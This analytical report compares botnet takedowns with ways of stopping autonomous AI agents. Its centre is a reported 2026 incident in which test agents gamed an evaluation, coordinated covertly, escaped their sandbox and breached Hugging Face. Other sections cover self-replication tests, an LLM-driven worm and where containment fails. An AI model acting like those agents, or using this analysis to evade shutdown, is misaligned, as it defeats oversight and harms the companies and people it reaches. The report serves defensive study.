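| Mariposa, 2009–10 | Arrested 42 days after the takedown | Others built new botnets with the same kit |
| Bredolab, 2010 | Arrested within hours | A second group controlled some bots within days |
| Kelihos, 2017 | Arrested at the same time | No known return |
| Mirai, 2017 | Authors pleaded guilty | Others still use the published code |
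| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Free | Original network did not recover |
| Necurs, 2020 | No known arrest | Largely gone |
| Emotet, 2021 | Apparently free | Returned after 291 days |
| Qakbot, 2023 | Free | Returned after 104 days |

The GameOver Zeus and Necurs botnets faded while their leaders stayed free. Rodney Joffe, who had led the Conficker Working Group, had mixed feelings about its success, partly because Conficker's author also remained free. "The operation was a complete success; unfortunately the patient died," he said in iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*.

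Criminal markets can also recover despite arrests, as the market for booters did within about six weeks of the first wave of seizures.

Emotet and Qakbot best support Foster's claim. Both came back while their alleged leaders were free, and in 2024 police were still asking the public to help identify Emotet's leader, known as Odd. This is what one would expect if arrest mattered, but it does not prove that arresting the leaders would have prevented either return, because both operations had several members.

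Eight well-known cases suggest, though they cannot prove, that an arrest is likely to matter most when nobody else can continue the operation. Levashov seems to have been the only person running Kelihos, so removing him left nobody to rebuild it. Škorjanc had sold his kit, Avanesov had rented out his botnet, and Jha had given his code away, so other people already had what they needed to continue.

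### Suspects beyond reach

American prosecutors accuse Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, of running GameOver Zeus, but he has never faced trial. The United States charged him in 2014, offered $3 million in 2015 for information leading to his arrest or conviction, and sanctioned him in 2016. Russia does not extradite its citizens. A reward is of little use if the suspect's own authorities will not arrest him, even when his identity is known. It may be more useful when the suspect is unknown, but Microsoft's reward over Conficker did not lead to the worm's author.

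Charges can still restrict where a suspect travels. An affidavit from the U.S. Department of Justice mentions that Levashov was indicted in Michigan in 2007. For ten years the indictment had no obvious effect on his work, which included Waledac and every version of Kelihos. Then he was arrested on a trip to Barcelona. Armenian police caught Avanesov when he was flying home from Moscow, and German police arrested Škorjanc in Germany on the American warrant. A suspect who never leaves a safe country avoids this risk, but has to give up foreign holidays and foreign business for as long as the charges stand.

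An indictment also makes evidence public. In May 2025 the Justice Department unsealed charges accusing Rustam Gallyamov, a Russian, of leading Qakbot, and went to court to keep more than $24 million in cryptocurrency it had seized from him. The charges described how his group had worked after the takedown, which gave companies something specific to look for. According to CrowdStrike, the indictment over DanaBot, a malware service that criminals rented, revealed that its operators had used two parts of the botnet for espionage.

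Sanctions work by deterring other people from dealing with the suspect. They discourage ransomware victims from paying, as with LockBit, and a cryptocurrency exchange that handles the suspect's money risks losing its banks. They would have less effect on someone who steals passwords and sells them to criminals, because his customers are already breaking the law.

### Malware that already ran by itself

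The researcher known as MalwareTech, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues that vendors exaggerate the novelty of autonomous attacks, because malware has spread without anyone at a keyboard since the Morris worm. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. No police force could have made an arrest in that time, and an arrest would not have stopped the worm.

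WannaCry is still spreading. The web address that MalwareTech registered in 2017 acts as a kill switch for its file encryption but doesn't stop the worm from copying itself. WannaCry, Mirai botnets and other automated attacks will probably reach any new server connected to the internet.

MalwareTech is right about how malware spreads, but much of the malware that police have pursued relied on people to adapt it. Conficker spread without help, but its author had to write each new version. MalwareTech notes that in ransomware attacks, it is mostly human operators who get from the first infected computer to control of the whole network. He thinks a simple script could do much of this work, and that criminals have not bothered to automate it because they are already winning.

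An arrest has never stopped a released worm, but it can stop the person who would have improved the worm. If a hostile agent could both spread and improve its own methods, police could not prevent those improvements by arresting someone.

### What an arrest would achieve against an agent

The nearest equivalent to jailing an agent is to stop it running, which removes its skill only if no copy survives. An agent that had obtained its own model weights might run in twenty places at once, whereas Levashov could be in only one. If defenders had a 95 per cent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, their chance of finding all twenty would be 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. One missed copy might have all the information the others had. In practice the chances would not be independent, because defenders would probably find copies at one hosting company together, while a carefully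 hidden copy might escape every search.

Police could still collect evidence. A seized server might contain the agent's passwords, payment records and the addresses of other machines, much as Netkairo's computers led to his partners. Defenders could also run a captured copy in isolation to see how it responds to different obstacles, which they couldn't do with even a cooperative suspect. But the copy might contain no information about where the others are.

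Deterrence is harder to apply to agents than to human operators. The threat of prison works on people who value their liberty and expect to get caught. An agent whose goal required it to keep running might avoid actions that would lead someone to shut it down, but it might equally conceal them, so it would be unwise to rely on the threat of shutdown as a deterrent. The people who build agents, rent them servers or direct them can still go to prison, and can lose money and customers.

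Police would also find fewer partners to set against one another. Levashov paid affiliates to infect machines and relied on Oleg Koshkin, who ran a service that hid malware from antivirus programs. *Kelihos botmaster Peter Levashov to be sentenced today* (Dissent, 2021) describes how the two men developed a system for disguising Kelihos several times a day. An agent able to write and disguise its own code would not need anyone like Koshkin, though it would probably still need to get computing power from someone.

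### Substitutes for arrest

A developer or host can end the agent's access to the model or the server it runs on, usually without waiting for a warrant. If the agent reaches its model through an account with that company and has no copy of the weights, closing the account removes all of its skill at once, which prison does not do to a human operator. However, the agent or the person behind it may open another account or use somebody else's.

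Deleting the weights stops an agent that has its own copy, but only if defenders find every copy. They could not easily confirm that they had found them all, because they cannot remotely detect a file on a disconnected disk. Deletion cannot work if the developer has published the weights, because thousands of people may have lawfully downloaded them. Police could not recall those copies, just as they could not recall Mirai's source code.

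Prosecuting those who supply or shelter an agent is the closest substitute for arresting an operator. An American jury set a precedent in 2021 when it convicted Koshkin of helping to keep Kelihos hidden. Most such prosecutions would depend on showing what the supplier knew. CDmon, an internet company that hosted Mariposa's domains, did not know what they were for, and it helped investigators once it learned. A provider that accepted a bribe to return a control domain would be easier to prosecute. Many companies that rented servers to an agent would be as unaware as CDmon was, at least until someone warned them.

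### A criminal's agent, a company's agent and an agent nobody claims

Arrest still works best when a criminal directs the agent. Police can seize his accounts and equipment, and his customers and partners have reason to worry. Arresting him may not stop the agent, because copies already running could carry on without instructions. His cooperation would then be valuable, particularly if he knew where the copies were or had built in a way to stop them. The Mirai case shows how much prosecutors will offer for such help.

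When a known company loses control of its agent, police do not need to identify anyone. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Richard Werner, a consultant at the security company Trend Micro, argues in *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that a developer cannot excuse itself by saying the AI acted on its own. He holds the developer accountable for three decisions: building a system able to act autonomously, testing it with reduced safeguards, and failing to contain it. He adds that nobody would accept such an excuse from a bank whose fraud-detection software had frozen every customer's account.

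His argument about responsibility is sound, but it does not make arrest the right tool. The main American hacking statute generally requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant acted knowingly or intentionally, and an engineer who misconfigured a test may not have. Victims can sue, and regulators can impose conditions or fines where the law allows. Containing the agent is more urgent, and the company can help because it has the logs, knows how the agent works and can probably switch off the systems it depends on. Threatening to arrest its staff could make them slower to report the next escape.

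The hardest case is an agent on hardware that nobody admits to running. Investigators found Netkairo because he connected from home in a panic, but an agent has no home connection to reveal. Investigators would have to trace the hardware through internet addresses, rental payments and unusual electricity use. If this led to someone who had knowingly sheltered the agent, police could arrest him, unless he lived beyond their reach, as Bogachev does. If the agent had broken into people's computers without their knowledge, there would be nobody to arrest. Police would have to clean those machines, probably without a delete command like the one that worked on Qakbot.

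## What autonomous agents have done in real networks and how they were stopped

The best-documented attack by autonomous agents is the one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Agents that OpenAI was testing got into Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face shut them out without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI took another week to discover that they were its own.

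Both companies have published accounts. A third account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of these researchers work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned. Because the records were so long, the researchers had other AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents made mistakes, so the report's counts are approximate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report.

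### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents in isolated environments, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. About 95 per cent of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

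The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task demands. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Some became coordinators and assigned work to others.

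About 700 agents joined the attack. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part because they expected it to help the group. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, according to its summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, instead concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was marked.

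### A clean-up that lasted two days

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this. Around 26 May, according to its technical report, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

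On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package server and it went down. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the flaws they knew about. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh server, which erased all the messages agents had left for one another, and resumed testing the next day. By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, agents were leaving messages again.

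In botnet terms, this was a fast and nearly complete takedown of a control channel, followed by a return within about two days. No agent had to survive the takedown for that return to happen. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet access were available, so new agents probably started with a tendency to look for both. Similarly, the Kelihos botnet kept returning because its operator still had his code. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the messages' significance. They treated the incident as a compromised server and let the same model continue.

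### What ended the attack

Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose private files. By about 16:00 UTC agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and in less than 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets. Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts, but nobody connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an IT company.

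At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues had identified as the main coordinators. The researchers think an outside process probably killed them, but do not know what it was. It was probably not an attempt to stop the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

This slowed the attack without ending it. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 separate actions by the agents, and noze gives the number for each day:

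| Date | Actions recovered |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The agents spent the first two days escaping from the test and preparing. About 28 per cent of their actions came in the last two days, some of them before the coordinators stopped. Later on 12 July an agent downloaded a large private file, and on 13 July agents changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed adding the change to the main code, but nobody accepted it. The remaining agents could continue without the coordinators because they still had the credentials and tools that the others had shared. A peer-to-peer botnet can similarly keep working after it loses its best-connected machines.

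Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by cutting the agents' network access and revoking the credentials they had taken. The last agent action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were using a Modal customer's program as an outside base. Modal says the customer had left the program open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not breached. Neither company needed a court order, because each acted on systems it controlled.

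The agents that were still running reacted mildly. One treated an unresponsive service as overloaded and waited. Another considered obtaining a new credential, and a third reported to the others that its route was dead. By contrast, the operators of Mariposa and Bredolab attacked companies after losing control of their botnets. Agents may not react as mildly next time. In this case, the coordinators were already gone, and the agents were using Hugging Face only as a means to an end.

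### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July. The company could tell that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used or who was running them. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July they took control of a group of servers there, and an alert from a monitoring tool led to OpenAI's investigation. In a separate test that day, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping one set of agents had therefore not been enough, because another could use what it left behind.

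Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked two because the attacker had taken them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI realised the two incidents were one. Hugging Face had also seen in its records the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

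For a week, Hugging Face had a record of the attack but could not tell who was behind it, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts. OpenAI could have searched them for Hugging Face's name on the day of the disclosure if it had suspected its own tests.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The company halted ExploitGym and at first cut off all outgoing network access from the research environment. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the model at issue. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

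| Interval | Time taken |
|---|---|
| First commands on Hugging Face's servers to administrator access | Less than 13 hours |
| First commands to lockout by Hugging Face | About 46 hours |
| Lockout to OpenAI's discovery of its role | 7 days |
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June to its halt of ExploitGym | 23 days |
| OpenAI's alert of 19 July to the shutdown of the last version found | 10 days |

OpenAI took ten days to find every version in use, even though it owned the model, ran the hardware and needed nobody's permission. Botnet hunters lack these advantages.

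### What the agents left behind

Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised servers, fixed the flaws and replaced the credentials. The agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests like ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that the agents also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or software packages.

Replacing stolen credentials only works if defenders know which ones the attacker has. The agents had disguised much of their data, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had collected. Hugging Face first tried to decode the rest with commercial AI models, but they refused much of the work because it resembled an attack. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have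 expected.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents had also reached four accounts on four other services. OpenAI found nothing there as serious as the intrusion into Hugging Face.

The damage was limited partly because the agents were not trying to cause any. Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face employees who reconstructed the attack, told Forlini that whenever an agent sent a potentially destructive command to the company's cloud services, it asked only for a simulation. An attacker that wanted to delete data would have had almost two days to do so, with administrator access or close to it.

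### GTG-1002: an account that the developer could close

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using its Claude models for espionage. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), the group targeted about thirty organisations and succeeded against a few. Claude did most of the technical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

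Anthropic took about ten days to map the campaign and ban the accounts. It also notified victims and worked with the authorities. The bans stopped the agents, but the people behind them kept whatever they had stolen and could switch to an open-weight model.

Anthropic could notice the campaign because the group was using its service. A developer whose model runs on someone else's hardware would see nothing.

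### Other incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests went back to April, so at least one of these problems may have gone unnoticed or unreported for about three months. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. As with OpenAI, stopping a test does not retrieve what an agent has already sent out.

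OpenAI was also late to learn that one of its agents had accessed an Australian government portal, and late to report it. The government did not notice the access promptly either, and it could not lock out the agent or check for damage until someone did.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Many of these incidents would not count as attacks.

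Criminals have begun using agents too. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig claimed to have found the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out entirely by itself, and named the attack Jadepuffer. The publicity apparently did not deter whoever was behind it. Within weeks Sysdig reported a second version that targeted companies' trained AI models, which may have no backup, according to Fortune (2026).

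### Patriot Bait: moving a botnet in six minutes

In the case known as Patriot Bait, one person used an AI assistant to move a working botnet to new control servers in six minutes. The person directed the work, so this was not an autonomous agent, but the case is relevant to ordinary botnet takedowns.

Suppose a botnet's operator needs six minutes to set up new servers and reconnect the bots, and defenders remove all of those servers three hours later each time, about as fast as Microsoft removed some of TrickBot's. The botnet would then be offline for 6 minutes in every 186, or about 3 per cent of the time.

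That calculation assumes the operator can still reach his bots through an old server or a backup channel. If police seize every channel at once, how quickly he can set up a new server matters little. Fast migration therefore weakens a series of seizures much more than a simultaneous one. It also makes secrecy more important, since ten minutes' warning may be enough for him to move his bots.

One operator moving quickly does not show that any operator could, because much depends on how the botnet finds its servers and how much the operator has prepared.

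### Can agents copy themselves?

The agents at Hugging Face left small programs on the company's servers and controlled them as an operator controls bots, rather than spreading like a worm. The models themselves ran on OpenAI's hardware, and the programs fetched new instructions every few seconds. Cutting the connection was enough to make the programs useless.

That would not have been enough if the agents had carried their own model weights. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the skills this would take. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides them into four groups: obtaining money and computing power, copying the weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on new machines, and staying there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 types of task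 when given ten attempts at each.

A model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of independent attempts has about a 52 per cent chance (1 − 0.93^10) of succeeding at least once in ten. But in a real network, an agent's first failure might reveal it. The tests also used simplified environments with weak security. They measured each skill separately, and a model that could do every part might still fail to do them all in a row. The models had particular trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running.

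The same institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. Those models were weaker than the ones that attacked Hugging Face, so the results probably understate what agents can do now. In the July incident, the agents showed some of the skills needed for self-replication by finding working credentials, taking over strangers' computers and storing their tools on outside services, all against real defences. The incident is not evidence that they could have stolen the weights and found enough hardware to run them.

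Nobody has publicly documented an agent that copied its own weights to outside hardware and kept running there after its developer tried to stop it. Criminals can already run agents beyond the developer's control by downloading models with published weights, but those agents still have an operator. The lack of a known escape is only moderately reassuring. OpenAI took 11 days to notice that agents on its own servers had reached the internet again, and it would have been far less likely to notice a copy running quietly on someone else's servers.

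## Which control points an autonomous agent leaves to defenders

A control point is a place where an owner, a company or a court can interrupt something the attacker depends on. An agent running on someone else's servers would still need hardware, electricity and usually a network connection, all of which have owners. Cutting an agent's control channel may achieve little, but an agent needs far more computing power than a bot, and defenders may be able to interrupt that supply.

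### What a captured copy reveals

Conficker's bots and its author had to compute the same domain names separately, so every bot contained the rule for doing so, and researchers could work out the names in advance. An agent doesn't have to store such a rule. If it loses a server, it can check which services it can reach and which of its passwords still work, then choose a replacement. Defenders with a complete copy of the agent would still not know the results of those checks. Language models also usually generate each word partly at random, so two copies with the same information may choose different replacements.

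Defenders could run a captured copy many times to see what it tends to do. Suppose it moves to one of five hosting companies in 70 of 100 test runs, and all five agree to watch for it. If ten copies are at large and choose independently, the companies would catch seven on average, but the chance of catching all ten is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. Agents' habits may be fairly stable, though. When OpenAI replaced the server where its agents had left messages for one another, new agents were using the replacement in the same way within two days.

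Copies of an agent that work together face the same problem as Conficker's author. If they lose contact, they need a prearranged meeting place or a rule for finding one, and a captured copy would contain that information. An agent that can work alone avoids this weakness but loses the other copies' help.

Analysing a worm's code normally shows which security flaws it uses, so owners know what to patch. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm that had no fixed list of flaws and instead used a language model to examine each machine and work out an attack. The researchers released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, and in seven days it copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent. It could look up public security notices, and it exploited three flaws published after the model's training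 had ended. It sometimes rewrote its own code to get past a security control, so a captured sample might not match the copies still running.

The program around the model changed much less. Guan and colleagues saw consistent patterns that security software could look for, such as connections on unusual ports and the same stolen passwords reused on one machine after another. They deliberately left out concealment, which a criminal would probably include. They also gave every machine at least one flaw and installed no security software, so the experiment shows that the worm could adapt, but not that it could survive on a defended network.

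### Servers, sinkholes and delete commands

The worm had no control server to seize. It was designed to run the language model on infected machines that had a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. Infected devices without a suitable GPU would send their requests to these machines, and if one went offline, the requests would go to another.

The GPU machines are still a control point. Only five of the 33 machines in the test network were GPU machines. If defenders disconnected all five and blocked access to GPU machines elsewhere, the other infected devices would receive no further instructions. This resembles removing the best-connected bots from a peer-to-peer botnet, but GPU machines should be easier to find because they are expensive and a company usually knows which ones it owns.

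The experiment did not test this plan. The researchers had too few GPUs to equip every copy of the network, so a shared pool processed the worm's model queries in the main runs. In separate tests, the worm set up the model and a working copy of itself on a new GPU machine in 69 per cent of 32 attempts. If defenders overlooked one GPU machine, the whole network might therefore start up again.

Sinkholing could work against the devices without GPUs, since they have to contact another machine. Defenders who took over the addresses those devices use could count the devices and leave their requests unanswered. An agent that runs its model on its own machine produces no such traffic, so defenders could not use a sinkhole to cut it off or count its copies. They would therefore have trouble judging how complete their operation had been.

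Remote removal would be harder still, because an agent might refuse a delete command like the one the FBI sent to Qakbot's bots, or have no channel to receive it. The nearest substitute is an adversarial input, text written to make an AI model malfunction, stop or reveal information. Defenders could leave such text on a decoy server where the agent might read it.

Researchers have often manipulated AI models with adversarial inputs, but they can usually examine the model or try hundreds of versions of the text. A defender may encounter a hostile agent only briefly and has to guess which files it will open. If the agent uses a published model, defenders can practise on their own copy, but the agent's builder can do the same and can also add a filter for suspicious text. Adversarial inputs might expose or delay some agents, but a takedown that depended on them could easily fail.

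Owners could still clean infected machines by hand. But copies of the experimental worm shared the passwords they stole, so any surviving copy could re-enter a cleaned machine if its password had not been changed. Owners would have to delete the worm, fix the vulnerability it came through, and change their passwords.

### How much hardware an agent needs

The main program of the WannaCry worm took up less than four megabytes, while the weights of a large AI model can fill the memory of several data-centre GPUs.

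Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 27 July 2026, is one of the largest models that anyone can download. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Most of them take up about four bits, or half a byte, so the weights need roughly 1,400 gigabytes of memory.

Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten of them could just hold the weights, but the model also needs working memory, and these GPUs usually come eight to a server. *Kimi K3* (2026), a setup guide from vLLM, a project that makes software for running AI models, recommends two servers when using H200s. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes a working installation of that size with about 103 gigabytes of weights on each GPU. That totals more than 1,600 gigabytes, presumably because some parameters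 take up more than four bits and some are stored on several GPUs.

If a typical infected home router has 256 megabytes of memory, it would take about 5,500 routers just to hold Kimi K3's weights. Botnets can be much larger than that. The four that police attacked in March 2026 had infected more than three million devices. But the routers would also have to pass intermediate results to one another over home internet connections.

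A botnet of routers is a very poor place to run a model as large as Kimi K3. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each new token has to go through 93 layers of calculation in order. If each layer ran on a router in a different home and each handover took 30 milliseconds, one token would take about 2.8 seconds and a 1,000-token answer about 47 minutes, even if the routers did their calculations instantly.

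Smaller models need much less hardware. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, a published model with 27 billion parameters, ran on a single GPU and succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse the task. A larger model from the same family needed two GPUs and succeeded in 9 of 47.

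| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights at 4 bits each | GPUs used in practice | Routers needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 16 (H200) | About 5,500 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 61 GB | 2 (H100) | About 240 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 (A100) | About 53 |

At four bits per parameter, the smallest of these models would fit on the graphics card of a good gaming computer, though compressing a model this far can make it less accurate. An agent using a small model could therefore also run on many home computers, university machines and company workstations. The cheap routers and cameras that make up botnets such as Aisuru could only relay the agent's traffic or carry out its commands.

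The size of the weights also gives defenders time to notice a copy being made. At 100 megabits per second, WannaCry's program would transfer in less than a second, the smallest model in the table in 18 minutes, and Kimi K3 in about 31 hours. Transfers between data centres would be quicker because their servers have faster connections. In one test by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers had set up those servers with suitable GPUs, simple security flaws and no defences, and given each one the address of the next.

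In some other runs, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the previous machine. Hugging Face could watch for suspicious downloads or block them, but it could not stop other people from sharing copies they already had.

An attacker who relies on open-weight models does not stay far behind the best proprietary models for long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. General scores do not measure hacking skill, but this lag suggests that a company's power to cut off its best model may protect others for only a few months, after which the attacker's main obstacle is hardware.

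### Where the model runs

Old takedown methods fit an AI attacker best when the model does only a small part of the work. Ordinary malware might call a model only to write a script or a convincing email. The rest of its code is fixed, so researchers can analyse it, find the control channel and perhaps use the update system to remove the malware. The calls to the model give defenders another control point. According to MalwareTech, the best-known example, PromptLock, was a New York university research project that nobody had used in a real attack, though it attracted weeks of publicity as the first AI-powered ransomware.

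If an agent gets its model from a provider, the provider can close the agent's account. Defenders would then not need to seize a domain, and there may not be one to seize. The provider first has to identify the account, which took Anthropic some days in the GTG-1002 case. An agent might also use accounts stolen from several customers at once.

If the agent runs a published or stolen model on rented hardware, defenders have to find the hosting company and persuade or compel it to act, as they did in the TrickBot operation. However, each copy of the agent may be hosted by a different company, and disconnecting one copy does not affect the others.

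Botnet and malware takedown methods are least suited to an agent running on hijacked computers. The owners don't know the agent is there, no customer record exists, and a copy that carries its own model doesn't need a control channel. Defenders would have to find the infected machines and clean them one at a time.

| Design, from best fit to worst | Old methods that still work | Main control point | What might survive |
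|---|---|---|---|
| Malware that sometimes calls a model | Code analysis, domain seizure, sinkholing | Its control channel | New versions from the same operator |
| Agent served by a provider | Disconnecting outside servers that hold its tools | Its account with the provider | The same agent using another account |
| Agent on rented hardware | Requests and court orders to hosting companies | The hosting company | Copies at other companies |
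| Agent on stolen hardware | Cleaning machines and changing passwords | The owners of GPU machines | Any copy that defenders miss |

A real agent could combine these designs, for example by using a provider's model for difficult problems and a smaller local one for everything else. Closing its account with the provider would then make it less capable but wouldn't stop it.

### Cutting off computing power, money and connections

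Defenders can try to stop an agent from obtaining hardware. Large cloud companies' main identity check for ordinary accounts is usually whether the customer can pay. Stricter checks would require customers to prove who they are. Payment services could also bar unregistered agents from opening accounts or moving large sums. These measures might work for a while, since the models in the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests had particular trouble with identity checks.

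A more capable agent could use a stolen identity or pay a person to pass the identity check for new customers. Small marketplaces that rent out GPUs for cryptocurrency are less likely than large companies to follow the rules, although they also have less hardware to offer. Checks on new customers also don't stop an agent that has broken into an existing customer's account.

If defenders can trace an agent to particular hardware, the provider can respond in stages. It can suspend the account or slow the GPUs on fairly weak evidence, because either step is easy to reverse. With stronger evidence of serious danger, it could cut the power or network connection by hand, which would still work if the agent had tampered with the remote controls. Switching off a whole data centre would also cut off other customers, perhaps including hospitals and other essential services. Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's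 domains shows how much harm defenders can do when they cannot separate a target from other users of the same service.

Internet providers can also discard all traffic to an address, which is called blackholing. This works well against servers at known addresses but less well against an agent that keeps changing how it communicates. Tor, a volunteer network that passes encrypted traffic through several relays, would hide from the provider which server an agent was contacting. An agent with its own model might keep working inside a company's network after losing its outside connection. And a provider in one country can't block traffic in another, so the agent might find a new route while the authorities were still asking for help abroad.

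All of these measures are more likely to end an operation if defenders act before the agent has copies in several countries and at several companies. After that, they may only hinder the agent and slow it down. That could still be worth doing, as repeated seizures weakened TrickBot, but defenders would have to keep repeating them. Account bans have at least stopped real attackers from using a particular service. The other measures have no comparable public record against an agent trying to survive.

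### The case that little has changed

MalwareTech argues that companies can protect themselves against fast, automated attacks with ordinary security measures. According to CrowdStrike figures he cites, criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to get from their first foothold in a network to another machine or to greater privileges, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. The average was already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so he doubts that AI explains the trend.

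Many companies take days to remove an intruder after the first alert, so human attackers can already move faster than they do. Buying an AI system that reads alerts faster would not help much if the company still needed half an hour to act. MalwareTech instead recommends making networks harder to move through and replacing stolen passwords immediately, even if this interrupts someone's work. These measures apply whether the attacker is a person, a script or an agent.

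The worm experiment partly supports him. The worm took about five days to reach half of the test network, because it had to query its language model hundreds of times for each target. SQL Slammer, which used no AI, reached almost every vulnerable system on the internet in under ten minutes. Guan and colleagues gave their worm an unusually easy layout, in which every machine could contact every other. They recommend dividing networks into smaller parts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, agrees that separating networks, isolating infected machines, revoking passwords and patching would still interrupt the worm's spread.

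Cost is another reason for doubt. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took full control of an undefended, simulated company network in three of ten attempts. MalwareTech estimates that each success cost between $8,000 and $42,000, enough for a criminal to hire several people. He adds that most criminals have little reason to build their own AI tools because they can already buy effective malware and access to company networks.

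This argument is weaker for agents that steal their computing power. An attacker who runs a published model on other people's GPUs pays almost nothing for each new victim, so even a model that often fails can keep trying. In the worm experiment, only 44 per cent of exploit attempts succeeded, but different copies retried the difficult machines until one got in. The Mythos result may also be a poor guide to later models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so against a real company with security tools.

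Defenders also usually assume that owners will have some time to patch a flaw between its publication and its widespread use. An agent that can turn a public notice into a working attack would shorten that time, and an organisation such as a hospital can't always shut down its systems to install a patch the same day. Patching would still be the right advice, but fewer owners would manage to do it in time.

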